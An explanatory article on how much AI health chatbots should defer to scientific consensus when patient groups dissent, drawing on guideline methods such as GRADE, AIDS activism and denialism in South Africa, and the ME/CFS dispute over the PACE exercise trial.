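# How Much AI Assistants Should Defer to Scientific Consensus When Patient Communities Dissent

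## What consensus, patient communities and deference mean here

AI assistants are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, that use large language models to answer questions from the public. Many of these questions are about health, and on some of them organised patient groups disagree with most of the medical profession. When asked such a question, an assistant has to decide whose view to give, how confidently to state it, and how much of the other side to include.

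The 2026 New York Times article *When Doctors Couldn’t Solve Their Medical Mysteries, They Turned to A.I* describes Deborah Holcomb, who has myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), a chronic illness in which even mild activity can make symptoms worse. She can be on her feet and moving for about half an hour a day. She finds chatbots invaluable for spotting patterns in her symptoms and exploring treatments, but she asks a doctor before making any major change. ChatGPT alarmed her by suggesting "regular exercise", which she said some doctors also recommend.

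Her last remark makes this case harder than one of plain error. Regular exercise is good advice for most people, and patients and researchers have argued for years over exercise as a therapy for ME/CFS. A model's training data may include every side of that argument. Holcomb pointed out that chatbots learn from the best evidence on her illness, but also from popular misconceptions and the pseudoscience that spreads among desperate patients. Telling ChatGPT to "defer to medicine" would not help much, since that could mean the body of research, the current guideline, or a local doctor's opinion.

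### Who asks, and why

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to OpenAI figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports billions of health messages a week. Some of these come from relatives. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* cites a company estimate that American users sent more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare in October 2026.

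Surveys provide evidence that does not come from the company. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, based on a June survey of 3,488 people. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults used chatbots for health at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. Of these regular users, 69% felt confident that they could tell true from false in what a chatbot told them about health, though the poll did not test whether they could.

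KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that about one in five people who consult AI about health cited trouble affording or getting care as a major reason. The share was larger among the young and the poor.

People with poorly understood illnesses have further reasons to turn to AI, according to dozens of interviews for *Doctors couldn't help them. They rolled the dice with AI*, a Times article that also ran in Malaysia's The Star. Their symptoms cross several specialities, and a diagnosis can take years. Many of these illnesses mostly affect women, whose symptoms doctors are more likely to minimise or treat late. Margie Smith, 70, saw an allergist, three lung specialists, an ear, nose and throat doctor and a cardiologist. Long chats with Claude, along with a Facebook group, then led her to conclude that she had long COVID (symptoms that persist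 after the infection) and that it had disturbed her body's control of functions such as pulse and blood pressure. She doubted that depending on AI for medical advice was good, "but it's the option that's available". *New AI tools are helping some people manage Long COVID* (The Sick Times, 2025) reported that other people with the condition have used ChatGPT to summarise research they would otherwise have to read themselves.

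Some of the stories end well. ChatGPT gave Patty Costello, who had been ill for more than a decade, a list of nine possible diagnoses. An allergist confirmed one of them, an immune disorder called mast cell activation syndrome, and she says she is about 80% better on medication. But the interviewees had answered a newspaper's call for stories, and many of the successes came from people with medical expertise. The stories show that an assistant can help where doctors have not, but they are very weak evidence of how often that happens.

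### From trials to a guideline

Medical consensus on a treatment usually starts with randomised trials. Investigators assign patients at random to the treatment or a comparison, so that the groups differ at the outset only by chance. A single trial can still mislead if it was small or badly run, or if its patients were unusual. Reviewers therefore collect every trial on a question and assess them together in a systematic review, which a guideline panel turns into advice.

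In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) set out the steps of this work so they could hand some of them to AI agents. The panel first frames a question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome, such as whether a drug reduces pain more than a placebo in adults with a particular disease. Before anyone searches for studies, the panel writes a protocol that fixes which ones will count. Reviewers then search the databases, discard most records based on title and abstract, read the rest in full, extract the numbers, and pool results that are similar enough to combine. They rate how much the pooled result can be trusted. The experts debate a recommendation only after that rating.

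Most of what a literature search turns up is irrelevant. Lin and colleagues ran their system on twelve questions from eye-care guidelines by NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England. The searches returned 25,744 records. Screening by title and abstract left 1,369, and full reading left 135, or about eleven studies per question. The best reason for taking a guideline panel's word is that a patient with a search engine cannot easily repeat this screening.

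The later steps need judgement. Panel members weigh benefits against harms, interpret conflicting studies, and consider cost and what patients value. The system's certainty ratings matched NICE's 86% of the time when a specialist worked alongside the agents, but only 69% when Lin and colleagues removed both the specialist and the cross-checks between agents. Some of that gap is machine error, but it also suggests that rating certainty takes judgement as well as data.

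Scientific consensus here means the position that most qualified researchers on a question hold. That position may be that nobody yet knows the answer. Researchers do not formally vote, so observers infer a consensus when evidence reviews agree and professional bodies in several countries reach the same position.

### How GRADE rates certainty

Many panels rate evidence with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Evidence from randomised trials traditionally starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies, in which nobody assigned the treatment, at "low". Raters then move it down or up. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* lists the grounds. Five of them lower the rating:

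- risk of bias, for instance when patients knew which treatment they were getting and reported their own improvement
- imprecision, when too few patients took part to pin the effect down
- inconsistency, when studies disagree without a clear reason
- indirectness, when the studies covered different patients or outcomes from those in question
- publication bias, when unfavourable results probably stayed in a drawer

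Raters can give evidence a higher rating if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have worked against the finding.

The table paraphrases the meanings of the four grades from *Peritoneal Dialysis Guidelines 2019 Part 2*, a Japanese kidney guideline. The last column follows a 2025 BMJ article by Gordon Guyatt and colleagues. HIFA, a health information forum, reproduced the article's main points.

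| Certainty | What the raters believe | Recommendation that usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | Strong |
| Moderate | They trust the estimate fairly well, but the true effect could be very different | Strong |
| Low | They have limited confidence; the true effect may be very different | Conditional |
| Very low | They have almost no confidence in the estimate | Conditional |

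A strong recommendation means the panel expects nearly all informed patients to want the treatment. With a conditional one, the right choice depends on the patient.

Raters grade the certainty of the evidence separately for each important outcome. This matters in disputes with patients because the same treatment can have moderate certainty for a benefit at twelve weeks and very low certainty for a harm at five years. Investigators may have measured the benefit carefully but stopped following patients before the harm could appear. A "very low" grade means the evidence is too weak to settle the question, not that the harm is absent or the treatment fails. An assistant that reports the recommendation without the grade omits an important part of the panel's conclusion.

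### Consensus, official guidance and the individual doctor

Official guidance is what a government agency or guideline body currently recommends. It often matches the scientific consensus but can differ from it for several reasons, most commonly because it is out of date. Lin and colleagues note that panels typically take more than two years to update a guideline, while the literature grows by over a million citations a year. In a live test, they updated a decade-old recommendation on lens choice in cataract surgery. Judges gave the old text a mean score of 1.53 for clinical acceptability and the new one 3.73, so someone who accurately quoted the official guidance just before the update would have served the patient badly.

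Guidance also varies by country. Health bodies in two countries can make different recommendations from the same trials because their countries pay different prices or run different health services. An agency's advice can also change when its leadership does, without any new study. Agreement among health bodies in several countries is therefore better evidence of a consensus than the web page of any one of them.

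An individual doctor's advice is different again. A doctor may have trained under guidance that a panel has since withdrawn, or may have read a trial that no panel has yet considered. Unlike a guideline panel, a doctor can also examine the patient. So when Holcomb says that some doctors recommend exercise, she is describing medical practice, which is weak evidence of what researchers believe and even weaker evidence of how exercise would affect her.

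Deference means adopting a source's view because of who holds it, rather than weighing the evidence oneself. Everyone does this, including doctors, because nobody has time to review 25,000 records before each decision. An assistant can report views without deferring to them, for example by telling Holcomb that patient groups warn against exercise and that some doctors advise it. It defers only when it presents an answer as its own on someone else's authority. The choice of authority then matters, because a consensus, a national guideline and a local doctor may each lead to a different answer.

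### What patient communities see, and whom they attract

A patient community is a group of people with a condition, or their families, who organise in associations, campaigns or online forums and take positions on it. These communities range from organisations that have staff and fund research to Facebook groups with a few active members. People join largely to share experiences. Among US adults who use social media for health, 36% told KFF that learning from people with the same condition or similar experiences was a major reason they did so.

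Patient communities can notice things that investigators miss. Patients live with a treatment for years, while many trials last weeks or months, and they notice effects that investigators didn't ask about. These communities also include people whom trials leave out, such as the very ill. Someone who can move around for only half an hour a day will struggle to attend a research clinic. Communities can also be large enough to detect rare harms. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, and a trial gives it to 500. The chance that none of the 500 is harmed is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. If a forum draws on 100,000 users of the drug, about 100 of them would be harmed, and dozens could post about it.

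The same forum is a poor guide to how common the harm is, because people who are doing well have little reason to join. If a drug harms 5% of 10,000 patients, 500 are harmed and 9,500 are not. If 20% of the harmed patients and 1% of the others join a forum, it will have 100 harmed members and 95 unharmed ones. About half the members will have been harmed, ten times the true rate. This bias grows over time, as members who recover drift away and those who stay ill keep posting. A group that forms around a supposed cure can have the opposite bias, because people who are disappointed by the cure leave.

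The reports can still be true, and all 100 harmed members in the example really were harmed. But the forum lacks a count of everyone who took the drug and a comparison with similar people who did not.

### Four kinds of claim

How much a community's word is worth depends on what it is claiming.

When a patient community claims that an illness exists, its members have the best possible evidence of whether they are suffering and how. They have much less evidence of whether their symptoms form one disease, or what to call it. The Star recounts the case of Caroline Gamwell, a physical therapist interviewed by the Times, who was given labels of anxiety, fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome over the years before a procedure confirmed a vascular disease. Surgery ended her pain, which had been real all along even though most of the labels were wrong.

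A claim that a treatment causes harm also rests on something patients can observe and sometimes repeat. A person who gets worse after exertion, recovers with rest, and gets worse again after the next exertion has done a crude experiment on herself. Such evidence is strongest when the effect is unusual and follows quickly. It is weaker when the complaint is common, like tiredness, or looks like the original illness coming back. Even then, a cluster of similar reports is a good reason to investigate. Researchers need the total number of people treated only to say how often the harm occurs.

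Patients are a much less reliable source on what caused their illness. They know what happened before they fell ill, but many things happen before any illness. If a million people experience an event, and an unrelated disease strikes one person in 1,000 each year, about 83 of them will fall ill in the following month by coincidence. Each will have a convincing story that the event caused the disease. Only a comparison with people who did not experience the event can separate coincidence from cause, and no individual can make that comparison from memory.

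Sincere testimony misleads most easily when it is about whether a treatment cures. Many chronic illnesses come and go. People try something new when they feel worst, which is when they are most likely to improve whatever they do, and hope affects how they rate the result. Costello's flares used to last days or weeks and then ease off. Her medication may well have caused her recovery, but her experience alone cannot prove it, and randomised trials are designed to address this problem. Mistakes about cures also do more harm, because people who believe a false claim may pay for the treatment, suffer its side effects, or give up one that works.

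Patient communities usually make several kinds of claims at once. A group may describe its symptoms accurately, blame the wrong cause and recommend a cure that does nothing. An assistant has to assess each claim separately, because a good reason to reject the cure does not justify doubting the symptoms.

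## AIDS: activists who changed drug trials and activists who denied the virus

AIDS damages the immune system so badly that people fall ill from infections a healthy body would control. American doctors first recognised it in 1981, and within three years researchers had identified the virus that causes it, HIV. Many of the early patients in the United States were gay men, who already had political organisations and knew how to find one another. Some of these patients and their allies changed how medicine tests drugs, while others decided that HIV was harmless. When South Africa's president took up that idea, his government held back treatment, and researchers estimate that more than 330,000 people died as a result.

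### What patients objected to

AZT, also called zidovudine, was the first drug approved to treat HIV. In its main early trial, 145 people received AZT and 137 received a placebo. The trial's monitors stopped it in September 1986, after 19 people on placebo and one on AZT had died, as the sociologist Steven Epstein recounts in *Impure Science* (1996). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug six months later.

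By the usual standards of medicine, the trial was a success. But it could succeed only if enough people in the placebo group died, and its rules barred participants from taking other medicines. The trials that followed were larger and longer. One, known as 019, tested AZT in infected people who had no symptoms yet and gave 428 of them a placebo. Some community doctors were incredulous to learn that participants could not take a drug to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia, the deadliest AIDS-related infection.

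Many patients could not get into a trial. Investigators wanted uniform groups, so they turned away people who had taken certain drugs or whose blood tests fell outside a set range. They also largely excluded women who might become pregnant. One New York site screened 150 people for a trial of the drug ddI and found three who qualified. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes Terry Sutton, who hoped an experimental drug would save his sight. The investigators ruled him out because he had already tried another drug for the same eye infection.

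Outside the trials, patients had few legal ways to get an unapproved drug. In October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators gathered at the FDA's headquarters. Many came from ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, founded in New York the year before. They wanted drugs released after Phase I, the first small safety tests, and an end to double-blind placebo trials, in which neither patient nor doctor knows who is getting the drug.

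Some participants were already breaking the rules. In the first AZT trial, patients pooled their pills so that everyone would get some of the drug. In Miami they opened the capsules and tasted the powder, because AZT was bitter and the placebo sweet. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a San Francisco group that advised patients on treatment, told researchers in 1988 that if a trial is the only way to get a drug, people will lie to get in and cheat once they are there, and the data will be worthless. Delaney probably overstated the damage, since blood tests found few people in the placebo groups taking AZT. His concern about recruitment had stronger support. Paul Volberding, who led the 019 trial, acknowledged that many elegantly designed trials failed because too few people joined.

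### What changed

In July 1988, the FDA began letting patients import small amounts of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. A year later Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, backed parallel track, a proposal by New York activists. It gave people who could not join a trial free access to the drug while the trial went on. Fauci said of the activists that "much of their criticism was absolutely valid". Investigators widened their entry criteria and let participants take other medicines. Activists gained voting seats on the committees that oversaw the government's AIDS trials.

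The activists' strongest example was inhaled pentamidine, a drug that prevents pneumocystis pneumonia. In May 1987 a group of them asked Fauci to recommend it. He refused because nobody had shown that it worked, and his institute didn't start recruiting for its own trials until June 1988. Meanwhile, patients and community doctors in New York and San Francisco ran their own studies. The San Francisco study compared different doses and had no placebo group. In 1989 the FDA approved the drug based on these studies, the first time it had relied solely on community-based research. Fauci had been right that the evidence was missing, but it could be collected faster, as the activists had argued.

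### How lay people became credible

Epstein identifies four ways activists got researchers to take them seriously. The most important was learning the science. Mark Harrington of ACT UP, a scriptwriter with no scientific training, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student who made the errors in Harrington's first talk, but he came to regard Harrington as an important contributor.

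Activists also presented themselves as the voice of the patients whom researchers needed as volunteers. They could tell researchers which trials patients would join and which rules patients would follow. They combined moral and scientific arguments, saying that opening trials to women and drug users was fairer and would also show whether a drug worked in everyone who would take it.

Finally, the activists took sides in debates about trial design that experts were already having, so there was no settled consensus to overturn. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein of Yale had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which study uniform patients under strict conditions, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the untidiness of ordinary medical practice. Activists argued for pragmatic trials, and government statisticians had been criticizing trial rules on similar grounds for years.

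The activists who changed drug trials also had knowledge that the investigators lacked about what patients would put up with. They could have this knowledge without being right about how the virus worked.

Epstein's account explains why researchers listened to the activists, not whether the activists were correct. The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, and they used those advantages to gain scientific standing. Researchers might have ignored a poorer group with equally good observations. The activists also did not speak for everyone with AIDS. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist, later said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

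Learning the science changed some of the activists' views. Jim Eigo of ACT UP once saw no need for placebos, but by 1991 he accepted them in short trials that could answer an important question.

### The push for early AZT

AZT had helped people who were already very ill, so starting it before symptoms appeared seemed sensible. Project Inform had built much of its identity around early treatment, and in August 1989 the 019 trial appeared to prove it right. Over an average of 55 weeks, 33 people on placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 in a similar-sized group taking the lower of two AZT doses, and the monitors stopped the trial. Project Inform wrote in its newsletter that the news should "sound the death knell" for the views of AZT's opponents, and argued that even people with healthier immune systems could reasonably start at once.

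European researchers were less sure and kept their own trial going. *Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994) reported on 1,749 symptom-free people in Britain, Ireland and France. The trial randomly assigned 877 of them to take AZT immediately and 872 to take a placebo, followed by AZT if they became ill.

| Outcome | Immediate AZT | Deferred AZT |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after three years | 92% | 94% |
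| AIDS or death within three years | 18% | 18% |
| Stopped the trial drug because of side effects | 99 people | 38 people |

The small difference in survival could easily have been due to chance. There were signs of an early benefit, as in 019, but it did not last.

Defenders of early treatment had two reasonable objections. The dose was twice what had become standard by 1993, and after 019, the investigators had let people in the deferred group start AZT if their count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV depletes, stayed low. Many did, which made the two groups more alike. But before they fell ill, the immediate group still spent 81% of the time on AZT and the deferred group 16%, a gap wide enough that a large, lasting benefit should have shown up. Volberding's longer follow-up of the 019 participants also found that the benefit wore off and that starting early did not lengthen life.

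Concorde also weakened the case for approving drugs because they raised CD4 counts, which activists had supported. The FDA had licensed some drugs on this basis to speed up approvals, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer. In Concorde, immediate AZT raised CD4 counts relative to the deferred group for up to three years, but survival was no better. Activists then split over fast approval, so the patient community had no single position. By 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which Harrington and others had formed after leaving ACT UP, was warning that fast approval might reward mediocre drugs. Project Inform organised a campaign to defend it.

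US health agencies made the same mistake as the activists. In March 1990 the FDA extended AZT's approval to symptom-free people with CD4 counts below 500, and the National Institutes of Health issued matching advice. But *The Lancet* urged doctors to be cautious, and the British immunologist Anthony Pinching listed fifteen questions that the 019 trial left unanswered. Anyone comparing expert opinion across countries in 1990 would have seen that there was no consensus on early AZT. Concorde's result applied to AZT alone, and doctors today treat HIV early with combinations of much better drugs.

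### The claim that HIV is harmless

Other critics rejected AZT because they did not believe that HIV caused AIDS. Their leading scientist was Peter Duesberg, a prominent virologist at the University of California, Berkeley. Gulf Today's *Farewell to Duesberg, a godfather of scientific disinformation* (2026) quotes him as saying, "That virus is a pussycat." In March 1987 he argued that HIV could not be the cause of AIDS, partly because researchers could find it in only a tiny fraction of the T cells that AIDS patients lose. He blamed recreational drugs, and later AZT as well.

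Duesberg was right that in 1987 nobody could fully explain how HIV destroyed the immune system. But researchers often establish that something causes a disease before they know how, so the missing explanation was a weak reason to dismiss the evidence that HIV caused AIDS.

Some patients and gay activists supported the idea. The *New York Native*, a gay newspaper, called AZT a poison and in June 1987 told readers not to take it, alongside an article by Duesberg's ally John Lauritsen. AZT was toxic at the doses then in use, cost at least $8,000 a year, and did not cure anyone. Many gay men also had reason to distrust the medical profession, which had long classed homosexuality as an illness. Epstein describes Michael Callen, a well-known activist who doubted that HIV caused AIDS. Callen was also in the group that asked Fauci to recommend pentamidine. He was right about pentamidine but wrong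 about HIV, so his record on one question was a poor guide to the other.

Several kinds of evidence refuted the denial. By 1993 better laboratory methods had found far more infected cells throughout the body, not only in the blood, and researchers had identified ways HIV could harm uninfected cells. Recreational drugs could not explain AIDS in babies, or in people with haemophilia who had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) note in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* that HIV also meets Koch's postulates, the traditional test of whether a microbe causes a disease.

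If HIV were harmless and the drugs against it were poisons, giving those drugs to millions of people should have raised the death rate. *Antiretroviral therapy and population mortality* (Suthar and Bärnighausen, 2017) reports that life expectancy in South Africa fell as the epidemic spread and largely recovered as treatment expanded.

Duesberg died in January 2026, but others still spread the claim. The Skeptic's *Peter Duesberg is dead, but his legacy of AIDS denial lives on* names the podcaster Joe Rogan as one of them.

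### South Africa, where the government held the fringe view

A trial reported in 1994 showed that AZT could protect babies from HIV. More than a quarter of those born to infected mothers on placebo caught the virus, compared with 8% of those whose mothers took the drug. In 1999 campaigners pressed South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, to provide it. He refused, calling AZT toxic, and later questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. His government restricted the use of nevirapine, another drug that protects babies, although the manufacturer had offered it free. It also obstructed a $72 million grant to the province of KwaZulu-Natal from the Global Fund, which finances health programmes internationally. The health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, promoted lemon juice, beetroot and garlic as remedies.

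Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated how many deaths this policy caused. For each year, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the difference between the share of patients the country could have treated and the share it did treat.

| Year | AIDS deaths | Could have treated | Did treat | Lives lost to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | 5% | 3% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 10% | 3% | 18,900 |
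| 2002 | 290,000 | 20% | 3% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 30% | 3% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 40% | 10% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 50% | 23% | 86,400 |

The total is 334,300 people. Treatment would not have cured them, but the researchers assumed it would have given them an average of 6.7 more years each, or about 2.2 million years in all. A similar calculation for nevirapine found that about 35,000 HIV infections in babies could have been prevented.

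The result depends heavily on the "could have treated" column, which is a judgement. The researchers based it on falling drug prices and available foreign money, and set it below the share of people in need that neighbouring Botswana (85%) and Namibia (71%) reached. The total drops to 226,800 if South Africa could have reached only 40% by 2005, and rises to 503,300 if it could have reached 70%. The researchers also attribute the whole gap to the government, though a shortage of clinics and staff might have slowed a willing government too.

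Nicoli Nattrass made a separate estimate by comparing the rest of South Africa with the Western Cape, which had defied national policy and provided the drugs. If the other provinces had matched it, about 343,000 fewer people would have died between 1999 and 2007, according to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*. The two totals agree less closely than they seem to, because the Western Cape is richer than most provinces and Nattrass covered more years. Both still put the loss of life in the hundreds of thousands.

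*Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, a later modelling study, estimated that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths between 2000 and 2014, and that a swift rollout with high uptake would have prevented 2.20 million. The difference of 480,000 is on the same scale as the earlier estimate, but it includes deaths from delays after Mbeki left office in 2008.

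The best-known opposition to Mbeki's policy came from patients. People living with HIV were at the centre of the Treatment Action Campaign, founded in 1998. The campaign taught its members the science of HIV and demanded the drugs that researchers recommended. It sued the government for confining nevirapine to a few pilot sites, and in *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign* (2002) the Constitutional Court found the restriction unreasonable and ordered the government to lift it. The ruling concerned protecting babies from infection, and public treatment for adults began only in 2004.

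In this dispute, patients defended the scientific consensus and South Africa's president rejected it. Other governments can also adopt claims that scientists have rejected, as the United States later did about vaccines and autism. If AI assistants had existed in 2000, one that deferred to South Africa's official guidance would have steered a pregnant woman with HIV away from a drug that could protect her child. Deferring to the scientific consensus would have led it to give her the same answer as the Treatment Action Campaign.

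## ME/CFS and long COVID: the dispute over exercise therapy

Unlike the Treatment Action Campaign, which fought for a treatment that researchers recommended, people with ME/CFS spent years trying to stop doctors from recommending exercise therapy. About 250,000 people in Britain and a million in the United States have the illness, according to *Are ME/CFS Patient Organizations "Militant"?* (Blease and Geraghty, 2018). No test detects it. NICE advises doctors to diagnose it when a patient has had disabling fatigue, unrefreshing sleep, trouble with memory or concentration, and post-exertional malaise for three months, and no other condition explains these symptoms.

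Post-exertional malaise is a worsening of symptoms out of proportion to the activity that set it off. It often starts hours or days later and can last for weeks, so someone may take a short walk on Monday and be unable to get out of bed on Wednesday. People with mild ME/CFS often still work, though they have usually given up their social life to do so. People with the most severe form stay in bed all day, and some need a feeding tube.

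In graded exercise therapy, a therapist and patient find an amount of activity the patient can manage and then increase it step by step. NICE recommended the therapy in 2007 and withdrew that recommendation in 2021.

### Why doctors expected exercise to help

The therapy rests on the theory that inactivity keeps the illness going. *Comparison of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise therapy* (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2011) describes a cycle in which patients avoid activity and their bodies lose condition, so effort feels harder and they do even less. Because deconditioning is reversible, a patient who gradually becomes more active should, on this theory, recover. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that aims to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, had a similar rationale, and its therapists tried to reduce patients' fear of activity.

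The theory made it hard for patients to argue back. If it was right, a patient who said that exercise made her ill was expressing the fear that the therapy was meant to treat, so her report was weak evidence. Patients believed that their bodies reacted abnormally to exertion, in which case planned increases in exercise would cause relapses.

Patients also had reasons for distrust. In 1970 two British psychiatrists attributed a 1950s outbreak of the illness at a London hospital to mass hysteria, and in the 1980s newspapers called it "yuppie flu". Blease and Geraghty cite an analysis of websites, textbooks and articles that found 89% of patient groups but only 24% of medical authorities treated the illness as physical.

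### The PACE trial

When British investigators first sought funding for a large trial in 1998, the evidence consisted of two small trials of CBT and two of graded exercise. They recount in *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial* that they later brought in a patient charity, Action for ME, whose chief executive joined the committee that managed the trial. The investigators also added a group for pacing, in which patients keep their activity within the energy they have, because the charity's members had rated it the most helpful approach.

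The trial, called PACE, recruited 641 patients at six British hospital clinics. All of them could see a specialist doctor. A computer assigned 160 patients to this care alone and the rest to this care plus a therapy, with 160 in pacing, 161 in CBT and 160 in graded exercise. Therapists offered up to 15 sessions over 36 weeks. Patients in the exercise group mostly chose walking and worked towards 30 minutes of light exercise five times a week, after which the exercise became harder.

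The entry rules required fatigue as the main symptom but did not require post-exertional malaise. About half the patients met a stricter definition, which requires that tiny exertions bring on fatigue. People too ill to travel to a clinic could not take part.

After a year, patients rated their fatigue on a 33-point scale and their physical function on a 100-point scale. Compared with specialist care alone, fatigue was 3.4 points lower after CBT and 3.2 points lower after graded exercise. Physical function was 7.1 points higher after CBT and 9.4 points higher after graded exercise. The investigators had set 2 points for fatigue and 8 for function as the smallest useful differences, so graded exercise met both thresholds and CBT met only the one for fatigue. Pacing did no better than specialist care alone. White and colleagues concluded that CBT and graded exercise were safe and moderately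 effective.

Everyone in the PACE trial knew which treatment they were getting, which risks bias. Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* that the manual for patients in the CBT group called CBT "a powerful and safe treatment". They cite an analysis of trials in many conditions, in which patients who knew their treatment reported improvements 0.56 standard deviations larger than patients who did not. PACE's confidence intervals imply a benefit of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. Bias of average size could therefore account for the whole benefit, though that does not prove that it did.

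Measures that depend less on opinion showed little benefit. After a year, the exercise group could walk about 30 metres further in six minutes than the group given specialist care alone, but almost a third of the exercise group did not complete the test. Wilshire and colleagues found no effect on fitness, days lost from work or benefit claims. The fitness result is hard to reconcile with the theory that patients recover by reversing deconditioning, since that should make them fitter. It also weakens the trial's evidence that the therapy is safe. *The PACE Trial Controversy*, a briefing by the patients Kindlon, Kirby and McPhee, argues that many participants may never have exercised enough to provoke a relapse.

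### The changed definition of recovery

The investigators' protocol, published in 2007 before they had any results, defined recovery by four criteria. *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2013) used easier versions of all four.

| Test | Protocol, 2007 | Published paper, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical function, out of 100 | 85 or more | 60 or more |
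| Fatigue questionnaire, 11 questions | Worse than before the illness on 3 at most | Total score of 18 out of 33 or less |
| Patient's view of overall health | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
| Diagnosis | Met none of three definitions of the illness | Failed at least one of the trial's own entry criteria |

A patient needed a physical function score of 65 or less to enter the trial, so someone could start at 65, get worse, finish at 60 and pass the recovery test for physical function. Simon McGrath, a patient with a biochemistry degree, wrote for The BMJ that 13% of participants already passed this test before treatment.

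The investigators explained that a threshold of 85 would have excluded about half the general working-age population. They set the threshold at 60 by subtracting one standard deviation (24) from the average score in a survey of English adults (84). That method suits scores that form a bell curve, but scores on this scale bunch near the top. Wilshire and colleagues give a median of 100 for healthy people under age 60 and an average of 57 for patients with mild heart failure, so a score of 60 is hard to reconcile with what most people mean by recovery.

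### How patients got the data

In March 2014 a patient, Alem Matthees, used Britain's freedom of information law to ask Queen Mary University of London for the data needed to apply the original definitions. The university refused. *Tribunal orders release of PACE Trial data* (Eliot Smith, 2016) reports that the Information Commissioner ordered disclosure in October 2015 and the university appealed. Matthees had no lawyer and did not attend the hearing, but sent written arguments. In August 2016 the tribunal ruled against the university by two to one. McGrath put the cost of the university's appeal at £245,000.

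Matthees then joined Wilshire and colleagues, a team that included other patients and a biostatistician at Columbia University, to recalculate the results.

| Outcome after one year | CBT | Graded exercise | Specialist care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, as published | 59% | 61% | 45% |
| Improved, by the protocol | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Recovered, as published | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| Recovered, by the protocol | 7% | 4% | 3% |

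The claim about recovery did not hold up. Under the published definition, for about every seven patients given either therapy, one more recovered than with specialist care. Under the protocol's definition, the differences were so small that chance could easily explain them.

The claim about improvement held up better than the drop from 60% to 20% suggests, because the advantage over specialist care shrank only from about 15 percentage points to about 10. Whether the remaining advantage is statistically significant depends on how many comparisons the analysis corrects for. The more comparisons a trial makes, the more likely one is to succeed by chance, so each must meet a stricter threshold. Wilshire and colleagues divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the six comparisons in the protocol, which gives 0.008. The p-values, 0.015 for CBT and 0.010 for exercise, both missed it. The PACE investigators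 would divide by two, which gives a threshold of 0.025 that both results meet.

At a later follow-up, typically two and a half years after patients entered the trial, the four groups no longer differed. The investigators said this was because many patients in the other groups had received CBT or exercise by then. Wilshire and colleagues left those patients out and still found no difference. Patients had chosen their later treatment, so neither analysis is decisive, but nobody has shown from PACE that the benefit lasts.

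### The charge of militancy

While patients were asking for the data, newspapers and some doctors portrayed them as dangerous. A 2011 *Observer* headline included the phrase "death threats from militants". Simon Wessely, a psychiatrist and leading advocate of CBT for the illness, told *The Times* that he had received death threats, though "not many", and felt safer in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also complained that patients abused freedom of information law.

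Blease and Geraghty found no evidence that patient organisations had encouraged threats or violence. They compared the organisations' methods to those of ACT UP, whose members also learned the science and argued with researchers about trials. Geraghty is not a neutral observer, since he also worked on the reanalysis. But when the tribunal asked Trudie Chalder, one of the PACE investigators, about harassment, she described little beyond heckling at a conference, and the tribunal found the accusations greatly exaggerated. Not all official rulings favoured patients. Another patient asked the university for PACE's fitness data, and in its *Decision notice* of March 2016 the Information Commissioner's Office let the university reject the request as vexatious.

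Some researchers received threats, which was wrong, but the threats have no bearing on whether 60 was a reasonable threshold for recovery. Doctors who dismissed the critics as militants missed a valid objection that anyone could have checked against the published protocol.

### The investigators' defence

Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, stand by their conclusions. They say that statisticians advised the changes to the main outcomes and independent committees approved them, all before anyone analysed the data. However, Wilshire and colleagues found no record that a committee approved the new definition of recovery, and the investigators have not said when they adopted it. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Response*, regard a trial's protocol as a contract, while the investigators regard it as a plan that they may improve.

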